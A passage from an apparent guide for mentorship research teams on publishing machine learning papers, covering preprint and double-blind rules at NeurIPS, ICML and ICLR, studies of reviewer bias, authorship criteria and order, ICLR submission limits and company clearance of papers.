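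The organizers' figures for the interpretability workshop cover only the workshop's own decisions, not how many of the 801 papers later reached a conference. Even that number would be hard to interpret, because the workshop welcomed papers that ICML had already accepted and papers under review at NeurIPS. Their later success wouldn't show that presenting at a workshop helps an unfinished project become a conference paper. A more useful figure would cover only papers not yet submitted anywhere else.

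### ICLR's blog post track

ICLR also reviews blog posts. The organizers of its blog post track say researchers have little professional reason to write posts, because they get less recognition than standard publications and "everyone is trying to establish themselves through publications". Researchers whose posts are accepted may present a poster in the main session, and ICLR had 58 posters from the track in 2026.

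ICLR's *2026* call for blog posts invited five kinds of writing:

- reviews of past work, including its shortcomings
- new perspectives on existing concepts or techniques
- discussions of problems in the field, such as reproducibility
- analyses of how recent advances affect society
- research ideas that the authors tried without success

Many short projects have a promising early result to report, which isn't on the list and would fit better at a workshop. But the track is a good place for a failed replication or a careful explanation of several conflicting papers. The organizers also wanted to avoid heavily engineered posts that take more than 100 hours, so a part-time team could realistically write a suitable post.

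Authors submit an anonymized post through OpenReview and add it to a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code. An automated system publishes the post online for reviewers to read. ICLR asks reviewers not to look through the repository's history, which may reveal the authors' names. It suggests that authors who want complete anonymity create a new GitHub account.

The track is only slightly faster than the main conference. Posts for 2026 were due on December 7, 2025, and decisions were due 76 days later, on February 21. The wait for papers at ICLR 2027 is 82 days.

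ICLR also bars authors from using a post to advertise past publications by themselves or their lab. If they discuss a paper by someone at their current institution, or by anyone they have worked with in the past three years, they must declare a conflict of interest, and reviewers then judge whether the post is critical and objective enough. In a joint project, these rules could easily apply to a post about the mentor's earlier work, even if the student author had never met the mentor's coauthors.

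## Can results be posted publicly before double-blind review?

Yes. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all let authors post a non-anonymous version of their paper online before or during review. Their double-blind rules restrict what authors write in the submission and, at NeurIPS and ICML, how they promote the work elsewhere. The rules don't mention LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, so a team that wants to publish a post there has to infer part of what is allowed.

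### The rules at the three conferences

NeurIPS has the most explicit policy. In 2026 it promised not to reject papers because a non-anonymous preprint existed on arXiv, another repository, a personal website or social media. The public version must not carry a label such as "Under review at NeurIPS", and authors who use the conference's template for it must choose the "preprint" setting. NeurIPS also warns that "aggressive advertising" of a paper under submission may count as a violation, but it doesn't define the term. One announcement on social media is probably safe, since the policy allows preprints there, but repeated promotion aimed at likely reviewers probably isn't.

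In 2026, ICML let authors post preprints and give talks about their work during review, but they could not advertise it as an ICML submission, in a talk or on social media, until decisions came out. A MATS participant could therefore present the work at a symposium in March but not tell the audience where the paper was under review. A student who writes "under review at ICML" on a public website to impress employers may be breaking the same rule. The rule had the same wording in 2025. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by conference organizers Huang, Mairal and colleagues, announces a new call for papers, which any team aiming for the January deadline should check.

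For its 2027 meeting, ICLR lets authors post their papers on arXiv before and during review, but it desk-rejects any submission that reveals an author's identity in the main text or supplementary material. It also makes every submission's authors public after decisions, or immediately if they withdraw the paper after the submission deadline.

This affects the next submission too. If ICLR rejects a paper on December 16 and the team submits it to ICML on January 22, a named version will already be online, along with its old reviews. ICML tells reviewers not to search for the papers they are reviewing, and NeurIPS tells them not to seek out earlier reviews of a resubmission. Whether a resubmitted paper stays anonymous therefore depends on reviewers following these rules, even if the authors never post anything themselves.

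| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named version online | Allowed on arXiv, other repositories, personal websites and social media | Allowed on preprint servers | Allowed on arXiv and other sites without peer review |
| Promotion during review | No "under review" label; "aggressive advertising" may be a violation | Talks allowed, but not as an ICML submission | No specific rule in the author guidelines |
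| When names become public | After decisions for accepted papers; authors of rejected papers can choose | After decisions for accepted papers; authors of rejected papers can choose | Immediately for withdrawn papers; after decisions for all others |
| Cutoff for other teams' recent work | March 1, 66 days before the paper deadline | Two months before the paper deadline | None in the author guidelines |

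### Do the rules cover forum posts?

NeurIPS tolerates personal websites and social media, so a LessWrong post should also fit its policy. ICLR exempts papers that have appeared on "non-peer reviewed websites (like arXiv)" from its rule against dual submission, and LessWrong is such a website.

The inference is a little weaker at ICML, which gives explicit permission only for preprint servers such as arXiv. But ICML then addresses authors who have posted a named version "online", without specifying where, and asks only that the submission not refer to that version. A cautious team could also put the write-up on arXiv and link to it from the forum.

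### One forum post from draft to decision

In the earlier example, a monitoring model missed almost half of another model's hidden failures. Suppose the professor, the student and the nonprofit researcher publish this result in a signed LessWrong post on February 4, 2026, thirteen weeks before the NeurIPS deadline.

The post can describe the result in full, but it shouldn't name the conference. A team posting in February hasn't submitted anything yet, but the post will still be online in May, when "we are submitting this to NeurIPS" would look much like the forbidden label. Although none of the conferences requires it, giving the paper a different title from the post also helps, because a reviewer who looks up the title won't immediately find the post.

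The post links to the team's code on GitHub, but the paper can't use that link because the address includes an engineer's username. ICML may desk-reject a submission that links to an identifiable repository, and NeurIPS makes authors responsible for making sure reviewers can follow any link anonymously. The team has to make a second copy of the code, remove names from the files and upload it with the paper. ICLR also accepts a link to an anonymous repository in the paper, but warns that either method will make the code public. A partner who doesn't want the code public can wait until the discussion opens and send the link in a comment that only reviewers and area chairs can see.

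The student's paper shouldn't cite the post if both report the same work. ICML forbids any reference to the version that names the authors, ICLR allows a nearly identical version online only if the paper doesn't refer to it, and NeurIPS lets authors leave their own preprint uncited. If the post reports an earlier, separate result, the paper should cite it in the third person, as "Lee and colleagues found" rather than "we previously found".

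Many posts fall in between, such as one that reports a single experiment of the four in the final paper. The conferences give no specific advice on these. It is probably safest to treat such a post as an early version and not cite it, provided the paper contains everything a reviewer needs.

The team also can't thank forum commenters or the mentorship program in the paper until it is accepted. ICML asks authors to omit grant numbers as well. Authors report conflicts of interest, such as money from a company whose product they evaluate, in a separate disclosure that ICML normally hides from reviewers. But some clues are hard to remove. For example, if a paper tests a company's unreleased model, reviewers can tell roughly where at least one author works.

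Forum readers may suggest a missing baseline in the comments, which is very useful in February. The authors can probably keep answering technical questions after they submit, but they should wait until September to answer anyone who asks where the paper is under review. Some commenters may also be reviewers. If a review in July repeats an objection from the comments almost word for word, the authors shouldn't ask the commenter whether they wrote it, because ICML forbids any attempt to uncover a reviewer's identity and may reject all of an author's papers for it.

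### When a reviewer finds the post

A reviewer can easily find the post by accident. One researcher interviewed for *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), a study of preprints in computing, described reviewers searching for related work with keywords from the submission and coming across the version with the authors' names on it. *The Double Bind* (Pranav, Storks and Lauscher, 2026) cites earlier research which found that over a third of reviewers deliberately search for preprints of the papers they review.

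NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for preprints, but a reviewer who finds one can continue because NeurIPS doesn't treat this as a conflict of interest. ICML also accepts that some reviewers will already have seen a version that names the authors. It asks reviewers to read the submission at least once before they search the literature on its topic.

The authors only need to act if a review mentions the post. A reviewer who doesn't realize that the same people wrote both might call the paper unoriginal or suspect plagiarism. Replying "we wrote that post" would reveal the authors' names, which NeurIPS forbids in responses, so they should write privately to the organizers, who know who submitted the paper. NeurIPS also bans nearly all links in responses, so if a reviewer asks for more detail, the authors have to repeat the relevant results in the response instead of linking to the post.

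ICLR's public discussion period adds another risk. Anyone with an account can comment on a paper, and ICLR requires outside commenters to use their names. An enthusiastic reader of the LessWrong post could link to it in a comment and identify the authors to every reviewer.

### Does a dated post prove who was first?

Many researchers post early because they fear that another team will publish the same result first. The NeurIPS rule on contemporaneous work, which has a March 1 cutoff in 2026, protects authors in such cases. It would be unfair to reject a paper for resembling work that appeared while its authors were finishing their own.

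ICML has a similar but more lenient rule. Authors don't even have to discuss work that became public less than two months before the full-paper deadline. If ICML keeps this rule, the cutoff for its January 22, 2027 deadline is November 22, 2026. ICLR sets no cutoff in its author guidelines, though it may give its reviewers one.

The protection has exceptions. At NeurIPS, any paper that influenced the submission counts as prior work, whatever its date. If a team read a rival's preprint in April and changed its experiments because of it, the team must treat that preprint as prior work. At ICML, work that shares an author with the submission doesn't count as independent, unless it is a preprint of the submission itself. A mentor's new post about a related project could therefore count as prior work for a participant's paper, even if it appeared a week before the deadline.

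In the example, the team posted its finding on February 4. If a rival team releases a preprint with the same finding on March 20, NeurIPS reviewers can't reject the team's paper for adding too little to it. If the preprint appears on February 20, it counts as prior work, even though the team posted 16 days earlier. The team can't point to its own post in the paper or the response to reviewers without revealing its identity. NeurIPS leaves difficult questions about dates to the area chair, so the team could privately ask the organizers to take the post into account, but they might not agree.

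The post is much more useful after the decision, when the authors can cite it openly and other researchers can see its date. It is less clear whether the rival team has to treat it as prior work. The NeurIPS rule covers "papers" that appear online, whether on arXiv or formally published, but it doesn't mention posts. A preprint avoids this doubt. It is also a better record, because arXiv keeps every dated version, while the author of a forum post can edit it later.

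### Six years of the ACL anonymity period

Researchers in natural language processing tried a much stricter policy. Their main professional body, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), runs the conference that gave an award to the MATS paper on steering Llama 2. According to Pranav and colleagues, early ACL calls for papers didn't mention posting versions online with authors' names. As arXiv became popular, individual conferences made their own rules. NAACL in 2013 and EACL in 2014 asked authors not to post their submissions, while EMNLP in 2015 and ACL in 2016 explicitly allowed it.

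In 2018 the ACL introduced an anonymity period, which ran from one month before the submission deadline until the authors received a decision or withdrew the paper. During this time authors could not post a version with their names on it or discuss the paper publicly. Authors who had posted one earlier could still submit, but had to tell the organizers and could not update the public version. The ACL also asked them not to advertise it on social media. The ban on updates was meant to stop "flag planting", where authors post a placeholder early to claim an idea and fill in the content later.

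The ACL defined a preprint as any non-refereed paper online and counted even an abstract as a version of the paper, so the rule would almost certainly have covered a detailed forum post. With a May 6 deadline, it would have allowed the February 4 post but not the same post on April 10.

Critics argued that the policy was hardest on early-career researchers, who needed to show their work to employers and could do nothing if similar work appeared during the embargo. The ACL repealed it in February 2024. Authors may now post and discuss named preprints at any time. ACL Rolling Review, the system that handles most of the association's conference reviewing, promised to give priority to reviewers who don't know who the authors are. The ACL also announced awards for work that authors hadn't publicized.

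### What changed after the repeal?

Pranav and colleagues studied the effects two years later. They collected 46,923 papers from ACL conferences between 2019 and 2025, surveyed 75 researchers, interviewed 14 people and analyzed 1,923 reviews. The 50 institutions with the most publications formed the top tier, the next 200 the middle tier and the rest the bottom tier.

The share of papers with a preprint during review, counted as those on arXiv before the submission deadline, rose from 19.9% in 2023 to 39.3% in 2024 and 47.8% in 2025. In 2019 the share was below 8% in both the top and bottom tiers, and by 2025 it had reached 52.2% in the top tier and 35.8% in the bottom tier. These figures leave out forum posts and preprints that appeared after the deadline, so reviewers could have linked a larger share of papers to their authors.

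The survey and interviews were mostly about fairness. Of survey respondents, 76% agreed that early preprints help well-resourced institutions more than others, and only 8% disagreed. Yet nearly half thought posting had no effect on decisions about their own papers. Interviewees were mostly indifferent to the repeal or in favor of it. One graduate student at a top-tier institution pointed out that well-resourced groups could get around the old rule by finishing a paper a month early and posting it before the period began. Other interviewees strongly opposed preprints and said anonymity protects underrepresented researchers.

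In the survey, 22% of respondents in a group of fields that included safety and alignment promoted their work before submission, compared with 7% in a group that included machine translation and research on languages with little data. This doesn't show that safety researchers promote their work unusually early, because the first group also included semantics and applications of language processing, and the whole survey had only 75 respondents.

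### How much did a known name help?

Reviewers reported whether they knew who the authors were. For papers from top-tier institutions, the average score was 3.47 out of 5 when they did and 3.21 when they didn't, a difference with a Cohen's d of 0.43.

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary, so it shows how large a gap is compared with the ordinary disagreement between reviews. Here the standard deviation must have been about 0.6 points, since 0.26 divided by 0.6 is 0.43. By the usual convention, a d above 0.2 is small, above 0.5 medium and above 0.8 large, so this effect is at the upper end of small. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a random review by someone who knew an author would be higher than one by someone who didn't about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

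The differences in the middle and bottom tiers were only 0.05 and 0.10 points, and neither was statistically significant. A separate test confirmed that the benefit was larger in the top tier.

Pranav and colleagues argue that the gap reflects reviewers' behavior rather than the quality of the papers, because every paper in the data had been accepted. But accepted papers still vary in quality. Reviewers may be most likely to recognize authors whose work is very good, and they may like a paper more because they know its subfield well. Both effects could easily account for part of the 0.26-point gap.

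The results for preprints are less clear. Top-tier papers scored 0.20 points higher when a preprint was available during review. Middle-tier papers scored 0.24 points higher, a larger difference but not a statistically significant one, so the results don't show that only famous institutions can benefit.

Recognizing the authors may also affect how useful a reviewer's comments are. For bottom-tier papers, an AI model flagged vague comments in 49% of reviews by people who didn't know the authors, compared with 28% of reviews by people who did. Clearer comments could help a newcomer more than a tenth of a point would.

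The study is weaker as a test of the anonymity period. The reviews date from late 2023 to mid-2025, so few were written while the policy was in force, and the study doesn't compare scores before and after the repeal. The finding that the policy failed to protect underrepresented researchers rests largely on what participants said. About 59% of the survey respondents belonged to affinity groups, so the sample is unrepresentative, though their experiences are valuable.

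### Evidence from borderline papers at ICLR

The ACL reviews include no rejected papers, so they can't show whether a known name affects acceptance. ICLR publishes its rejections, and *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) uses them to study 10,416 papers from 2019 to 2025 that scored close to the acceptance threshold, where an area chair has to make a judgment call.

Among borderline papers with the same scores, those without an author from a top-25 computer science institution were accepted less often. The gap was 3.4 percentage points when an arXiv preprint had made the authors identifiable before the decision, and 0.2 points without such a preprint.

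Ibrahim and colleagues then checked whether area chairs had held authors from other institutions to a higher standard. If they had, the accepted papers from those institutions should have been better than the rest, but they received fewer citations. The researchers found no evidence of a higher standard. They don't claim that the process was fair, because fame also attracts citations. Area chairs may be treating a famous institution as a sign of quality, which double-blind review should prevent even if the guess is often right.

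The overall gap in the earlier years was small and did not pass the study's strictest statistical test, but the 2.8-point gap in 2026 did. The comparison between papers with and without preprints is less certain, because authors choose whether to post, and the area chair may never have seen the preprint.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that posting hurts a little-known team's chances, because the 3.4-point gap is between two groups that both posted preprints. Famous authors may benefit from being recognized, while everyone else does about as well as they would have anonymously.

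The study classified each paper by its most prestigious author, so joint projects often count as famous. One professor at a top-25 institution would put the whole team in that favored group. The classification probably doesn't reflect the reputation of a safety nonprofit or an AI company, which may matter just as much to a reviewer who works on safety.

### Is it better to wait?

Early posting probably most clearly benefits well-known mentors and professors, along with the newcomers who publish with them. An unknown team benefits less from recognition but needs readers more. One student at a less prominent institution told Pranav and colleagues that the anonymity period had reinforced "academic isolation", because researchers need to be visible to find collaborators.

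Neither study measured the effect of a forum post. A reviewer who follows LessWrong may think better of a paper by a respected member, while one who considers the forum overconfident may think worse of the same paper. Most conference reviewers have probably never seen the post.

Waiting can take months. Under an ACL-style rule, a team that submitted to NeurIPS in 2026 would have had to stay publicly silent from April 6 to September 24, or more than 24 weeks. If NeurIPS rejected the paper and the team submitted it to ICLR the next day, the silence would last until December 16, more than 36 weeks in total. That is a long delay for a result about a monitor that an AI company is about to use. The team could warn the company privately, but other developers with similar monitors wouldn't hear about it.

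A team that withholds its results also does little to make review fairer, because its better-known competitors will keep posting theirs. Commenters in *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (2023) expected authors to post preprints early if their names would help and late if they wouldn't. A team can make reviewers less likely to identify it by posting under a pseudonym until the decision. But participants would then get no public credit during the months when many are looking for work, and readers would have less reason to trust the result.

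For most joint teams, the effect on review is too small and uncertain to justify holding back a useful finding. In the example, the student has a better reason to wait than the professor, because the failure rate had changed between runs and a mistake in a signed post would be hard to take back. Two more weeks of repeated runs would move the post from February 4 to February 18, still before the NeurIPS cutoff for contemporaneous work and eleven weeks before the paper is due.

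## Who counts as an author, and in what order?

Before submitting to one of the three main conferences, a team has to agree on who is an author and whose name comes first. It can change little afterward, even though reviewers don't see the names. A professor and a student usually care a lot about both, but a nonprofit researcher may care about neither, so the team can easily put off the discussion until the week of the deadline.

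### What each position signals

In machine learning, the first author has normally done most of the work, and the last author is normally the senior researcher who supervised it. The people in between are listed roughly in order of contribution. Two people who contributed about equally can share first authorship, which the paper marks with a footnote.

Yang, Pei and Wu (2025), in *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, tested how well author order matches each author's share of the writing. Researchers who use LaTeX often define their own shortcuts, called macros, and reuse them from paper to paper. They traced each author's macros through the source files of 730,914 arXiv papers to estimate who wrote which parts. In computer science, the estimated contribution fell strongly from earlier to later positions in the author list. Across all fields, first authors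 concentrated on sections such as methods and results, and last authors on the introduction and discussion.

The method works fairly well but misses some writers. When Yang and colleagues compared its results with authors' own statements in four journals, 88% of the people it identified as writers had reported writing, but it identified only 69% of those who reported writing. It may also undercount junior authors, who have few earlier papers to take macros from, and it can't identify who ran the experiments.

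Shared first authorship carries slightly less credit than the term suggests. Levenstein Lab's *Authorship Guidelines* call it a gray area because some readers still rank the two names. Citations make this worse. *Every Author as First Author* (2023), a light-hearted proposal to print all the names on top of one another, points out that citing a paper by its first author's surname promotes that person every time.

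The machine learning professor Bastian Rieck writes in *Carthusian Citation Credits* that academic hiring often relies on author position, even when a paper explains who did what. Some universities recognize only first, joint first or last authors, so a PhD student who is third author could get no credit there for months of work.

The usual pattern also doesn't hold for everyone. *Understanding gender equity in author order assignment* reports that at three leading conferences between 1996 and 2016, the most junior author was more likely to be first and the most senior more likely to be last. For women, these effects disappeared or reversed. In interviews with 38 students and faculty members, women reported raising author order earlier than men did. The data can't show why the pattern differs, but a junior researcher shouldn't assume they will be listed first by default.

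### Theory papers, forum posts and company reports

Mathematics, economics and theoretical computer science usually list authors alphabetically. Joint Mathematics Meetings' *Joint Research and its Publication* explains that mathematicians' ideas grow out of long discussions, so asking who contributed which one is often meaningless. Almost 60% of joint mathematics papers from 2009 to 2013 were in alphabetical order. (Some were probably alphabetical by chance, since two names in random order will be alphabetical half the time.)

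The difference can cause trouble in theoretical alignment research, where a mathematician may work with a machine learning student. If they list their names alphabetically, the mathematician's colleagues won't infer anything from the order, but a machine learning hiring committee may assume the first author did most of the work. A footnote saying that the order is alphabetical helps those who read it.

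Bylines matter much less on a forum. LessWrong describes co-authors as "purely for display and karma attribution purposes". The poster adds them in the post's settings, with no deadline. An author list can also grow between a post and a paper, as happened when Alex Turner joined Nina Rimsky's work on steering Llama 2.

Company reports may name no individuals. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, discusses a paper that names OpenAI as its author. Its closest comparison is the physics paper that verified the Higgs boson, which has "ATLAS Collaboration" on the author line and nearly three thousand names at the end. The blog argues that OpenAI should likewise list everyone who worked on the model if it publishes the paper. Participants who contribute to a report under a company's name should ask whether it will include such a list, because without one they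 have no record of their contribution to show an employer.

### A test from medical journals

The best-known written test of authorship comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. They made a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analyzing or interpreting its data.
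2. They drafted the paper or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for the work, so that someone properly investigates any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Raising money, general supervision, administration and language editing don't by themselves make someone an author. People who did only these things belong in the acknowledgments. But a team can't exclude someone by keeping the draft from them, because anyone who meets the first criterion must get the chance to meet the others.

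NeurIPS and ICLR don't set out a test comparable to the ICMJE criteria in their author instructions, so a machine learning team that uses those criteria does so by choice. NeurIPS does bar AI agents and language models from being authors because authors have to take responsibility for the work, and ICMJE bars chatbots for the same reason. A participant whose AI agent wrote most of the code is therefore responsible for all of it.

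A contribution statement describes what each person did. The most common format is NISO's *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)*, which became a US standard in 2022. It has 14 roles, from conceptualization (forming the ideas and goals) to visualization (making the figures). Several fit joint projects well. For example, NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* include computing under "resources" and mentorship from outside the core team under "supervision". NISO warns that CRediT is not designed to determine authorship, and a person can have a role in the statement without being an author.

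### Five people and one paper

Suppose a participant spends twelve weeks full-time on a project and then finishes the paper with a PhD student, who joins three weeks before the deadline to run the baselines. A nonprofit researcher proposed the question and mentors the participant for one or two hours a week. A professor pays for the computing, and a research manager from the program keeps the work on schedule.

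| Person | CRediT roles | Result under the ICMJE criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Investigation, software, formal analysis, original draft | Author |
| Nonprofit mentor | Conceptualization, supervision | Author, after reviewing the draft critically |
| PhD student | Investigation, validation | Author, after helping to write or review the draft |
| Professor | Resources, funding acquisition | Acknowledged only |
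| Research manager | Project administration | Acknowledged only |

The three authors also have to approve the final version and accept responsibility for it.

The mentor spent 12 to 24 hours on the project during the program, while the participant spent 480. ICMJE sets no minimum hours, so proposing the question can be enough to meet the first criterion. If the program had assigned someone else's question and the mentor had only checked on progress each week, that would be general supervision, which doesn't meet it. To meet the second criterion, the mentor also has to read the draft properly. A mentor who has moved to another project by then may approve the draft without comment, which isn't enough.

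The PhD student worked for only three weeks but produced data essential to the paper. The team therefore has to invite the student to comment on the draft, even though the deadline is two days away.

The professor and the research manager could both become authors by doing more. A professor who notices that a comparison is unfair and helps redesign it has contributed to the design. MATS describes its research managers as helping with research strategy as well as coordination, so a manager who suggests the decisive experiment might also qualify. The nonprofit engineer in the earlier example has a strong claim to authorship, because the engineer built the test environment that produced the data.

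The participant should probably be first, the PhD student second and the mentor last, but the PhD student may need a first-author paper for a thesis. *Authorship ethics* (2021), a review of earlier research, describes a survey by Macfarlane in which 32% of respondents would give first place in a hypothetical case to whoever needed it for their career, while only 6% would give it to the most senior person. Macfarlane calls ordering by career need "gift ordering". It works well between a student and a nonprofit mentor who doesn't need the credit, but not when both junior researchers need first place. Sharing first place with someone who had worked for 3 weeks would be hard to justify to someone who had done 480 hours.

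### Where academic and safety habits differ

Many academics would list a professor who provided only the computing as an author, probably last. In much of the natural sciences, the last place goes to the head of the laboratory that hosted the work. The organizers of ICLR acknowledge that junior researchers can't always control which papers their professor expects to be on. A nonprofit researcher used to forum posts might just thank the professor for the computing, which is what ICMJE recommends.

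Open research projects tend to be more generous than ICMJE to junior and occasional contributors. *Credit and authorship*, the policy of a multi-university interpretability project called ARBOR, describes several invented cases. In one, an artist joins during the writing and makes diagrams that everyone wants in the paper. ARBOR would make the artist an author, whereas ICMJE would first ask whether the diagrams were a substantial contribution to the research and whether the artist had reviewed the text.

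In another case, a professor writes down an idea, runs a few experiments and forgets about it. Months later an undergraduate takes over, does most of the work and writes the paper, while the professor does little more than copyediting. ARBOR makes the undergraduate first author and keeps the professor on the list because the original ideas and results mattered. The professor clearly meets the first ICMJE criterion, but copyediting wouldn't meet the second. Someone who only asked an interesting question and encouraged the people who answered it gets an acknowledgment instead of authorship.

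In *Collaboration & Credit Principles* (2019), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah argues for sharing credit when in doubt, since leaving out someone who deserved it often does more harm than including someone who didn't. This seems right for a participant or an engineer whose contribution is borderline. The argument is weaker for a senior researcher, who gains little from one more paper and may get most of the credit for it anyway.

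Olah also recommends writing a contribution statement that everyone accepts before discussing the order. People often care most about credit for one thing they did, and listing all the work reminds them what the others contributed. If they still disagree, he suggests bringing in a neutral third party, ideally their lowest shared manager. A professor and a nonprofit mentor have no shared manager, so a joint team would need a respected outsider.

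### What the programs publish

Apart Research's *Authorship Contribution Guidelines* are a rare example of a written policy from a safety organization that runs research programs. Apart bases author positions on people's usual contributions but decides each case separately. It expects papers to include a contribution section, because a middle author may have built all the infrastructure and have no other way to prove it on a CV. Participants must list Apart as at least a secondary affiliation on papers that come directly from its projects.

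MATS and SPAR state no authorship policy in their main information for applicants and mentors, though MATS indicates what to expect in some groups. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda offers each pair of participants 1.5 hours of supervision a week and describes a co-first-author paper as the typical result. Shared first authorship is a natural solution for people working in pairs. SPAR leaves most project decisions to its mentors, who spend 2 to 10 hours a week on each project, so a participant should ask the mentor about authorship before joining.

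None of these policies describes a real authorship dispute in a mentorship program. Olah knew of collaborations that had ended and people who had left their teams over credit, but he named nobody, and his essay covers machine learning in general. The lack of named cases is weak evidence that disputes are rare, because Olah notes that people are often ashamed to raise credit issues, and a participant who hopes for a mentor's endorsement has an extra reason to stay quiet.

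### When the author list closes

ICLR 2027 closes each paper's author list when abstracts are due, several days before the full paper. After that, nobody can join or leave the list, and ICLR makes no exceptions. Authors can change the order until the paper deadline. The guidelines are inconsistent about reordering after that deadline, since one passage forbids any further change and another allows reordering while authors respond to reviews. It is safer for a team to treat the order as final once it submits the paper.

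NeurIPS was more flexible in 2026. It kept the author list open until the full paper was due and lets authors reorder their names as late as the camera-ready version. But no one can add or remove an author after submission, even once the paper is accepted.

These rules could easily hurt the PhD student in the example. If the student started on the baselines the day after the ICLR abstract deadline, the team couldn't add the student as an author, however much work the student did. The team could thank the student in the final version or hold the paper for ICML, 17 weeks later. The same problem arises if the original authors have moved on by the time the reviews arrive and a labmate runs the new experiments.

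For late authorship disputes at medical journals, ICMJE tells editors to accept a change of authors only with an explanation and a signed agreement from everyone involved. If people can't agree on who qualifies, the institution where they did the work should investigate. When a team comes from a university, a nonprofit and a mentorship program, it may be unclear which institution that is.

At ICLR, an author who feels cheated would gain little by withdrawing the paper, because the withdrawn version would stay online with the disputed author list.

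Newcomers should also create an OpenReview profile early. NeurIPS and ICLR require one for every author, and moderators can take up to two weeks to approve a profile without an institutional email address. Participants between jobs or degrees are the most likely to lack an institutional address.

### The money behind each name

The final version of a NeurIPS paper must also list any third-party support its authors received for the work in the 36 months before submission, including stipends, computing and help with programming. For a paper submitted on May 6, 2026, that period began in May 2023. The participant's program stipend counts, and so does a foundation grant that paid for the mentor's time.

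A separate statement covers competing interests, meaning financial relationships outside the project that people could think influenced the paper. Examples include part-time jobs, lecture fees and donated hardware, whatever the amount. If the PhD student had a paid internship in 2024 at the company whose model the team tested, the statement should include it. Authors don't have to list their main affiliation again.

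The questions cover only authors. A professor who is only thanked for providing computing doesn't have to declare consulting income, but would have to if listed as an author. The computing should still be reported as support for the work.

### ICLR's limit for unpublished teams

For 2027, ICLR allows each author only one submission that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. To qualify, an author needs at least one accepted publication at a venue on ICLR's list, which includes the main machine learning, language, vision and robotics conferences and a few journals. Forum posts and preprints don't count, and neither does a record in law or physics.

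ICLR introduced the limit because submissions were growing faster than the number of experts available to review them. About 20% of submissions in 2026, or roughly 4,000 papers, had no author who was reviewing for the conference. About 40% of these had an author with more than one such paper. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of the 4,000 and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by teams with a reviewer. Given that year's overall acceptance rate of 27.4%, the two rates were probably around 15% and 30%.

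Inexperienced teams write weaker papers on average, so these figures don't mean that adding a published author would double a team's chances. The organizers noticed many papers from this group that were clearly low-quality or AI-generated, but they also accepted excellent ones. The 2026 count was based on who reviewed, so it included some researchers who would have qualified but didn't serve.

The limit still makes a published mentor much more valuable to a program. Suppose a nonprofit mentor with no qualifying publication supervises three projects, each with an unpublished participant, and is an author on all three papers. The mentor can submit only one of them to ICLR. If all three teams submit, ICLR will desk-reject two at random. If the mentor had one accepted paper at NeurIPS, they could submit all three.

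The published mentor would have to review in return. ICLR requires each paper to have at least one author registered to review three or more papers, unless no author qualifies. Anyone with three or more submissions must review at least six papers. If a paper has a qualified author but nobody registers, ICLR will desk-reject it.

Teams with an unpublished mentor can send two papers to another conference or bring in a qualified academic who does real work on them. They could also leave the mentor's name off two papers, but this would be unfair if the mentor had met the usual criteria for authorship.

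### Gift authorship

ICLR's organizers admit that the limit gives qualified researchers an incentive to "peddle" gift authorships on work they didn't contribute to. The organizers say they are watching for these arrangements, ask people to report them by email, and trust senior researchers to refuse.

ICLR also limits every author to 20 submissions, partly to stop people from using co-authors to get around the newcomer rule on a large scale. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded that number in 2026. The organizers doubted that anyone could contribute meaningfully to 20 papers, but worried that a lower limit would hurt junior members of large groups. The cap leaves a lot of room for abuse, because a researcher could put their name on 20 papers and still have to review only six.

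A gift author can also harm the team, because someone who did no work on a paper has little reason to protect it from penalties for neglected reviewing. At NeurIPS, if an author who is also a reviewer misses the review deadline, all of their co-authors can lose access to the reviews of their own papers for the first five days of the response period. Gross negligence can lead to desk rejection of the reviewer's own papers. ICLR may also reject an author's papers if they have three or more submissions and don't finish their reviews.

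The professor in the example is a hard case. They are probably a qualified reviewer and have given the project something it needed, so listing them would follow academic custom and free the participant from the limit. But it would still be gift authorship under the ICMJE criteria. The team can avoid the problem by asking the professor to help choose the baselines and criticize the draft, and listing them only if they do.

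## What happens when an AI company must clear the paper?

An AI company may have to approve a paper before the team can submit it, even if the experiments are finished and the author list is settled. The company checks for anything that could break a contract, expose users, or help attackers or competitors. This review can take days or months, and sometimes the company can refuse approval.

### Why a paper needs clearance

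The most common reason a paper needs clearance is probably that a co-author works for the company. Employment contracts usually require staff to get permission before publishing anything related to their job. A MATS participant whose mentor works for the company may therefore need clearance even if they ran every experiment alone on a public model.

Outside partners can have their own confidentiality obligations if they get confidential data or early access to a model. A professor who signs a confidentiality agreement to study user conversations or test an unreleased model must still follow it if the company researcher leaves the project or is taken off the author list.

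Funding usually creates weaker obligations. A company can give a lab an unrestricted grant and ask only for a mention in the paper's funding statement. But if it pays for a specific project through a research contract, it will usually want to read the draft before publication.

Companies organize clearance in different ways, but the employee's manager typically reads the draft first. Lawyers then look for inventions to patent and for promises the company has made to others. Security staff look for details that would help attackers, and communications staff look for claims that could end up in the news. The company may then approve the paper, ask for changes, delay it, or refuse.

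A paper may need the company's approval more than once. If conference reviewers ask for new results, a team that needs two weeks to clear a new figure probably won't be able to include it in its reply. The final version may also need another check if it differs much from the one the company approved.

### Comment, delay, redact or block

A company's "review" can mean four quite different things, and a contract should specify which of them it allows.

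| Company's right | What the company can do | What the authors can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Read the draft and suggest changes | Reject the suggestions and publish |
| Delay | Hold the paper for a fixed period | Publish all of it when the period ends |
| Redact | Remove particular facts, such as details of users or training methods | Publish the rest, if it still supports the conclusions |
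| Block | Refuse permission for the whole paper | Publish only what they can redo without the company's material |

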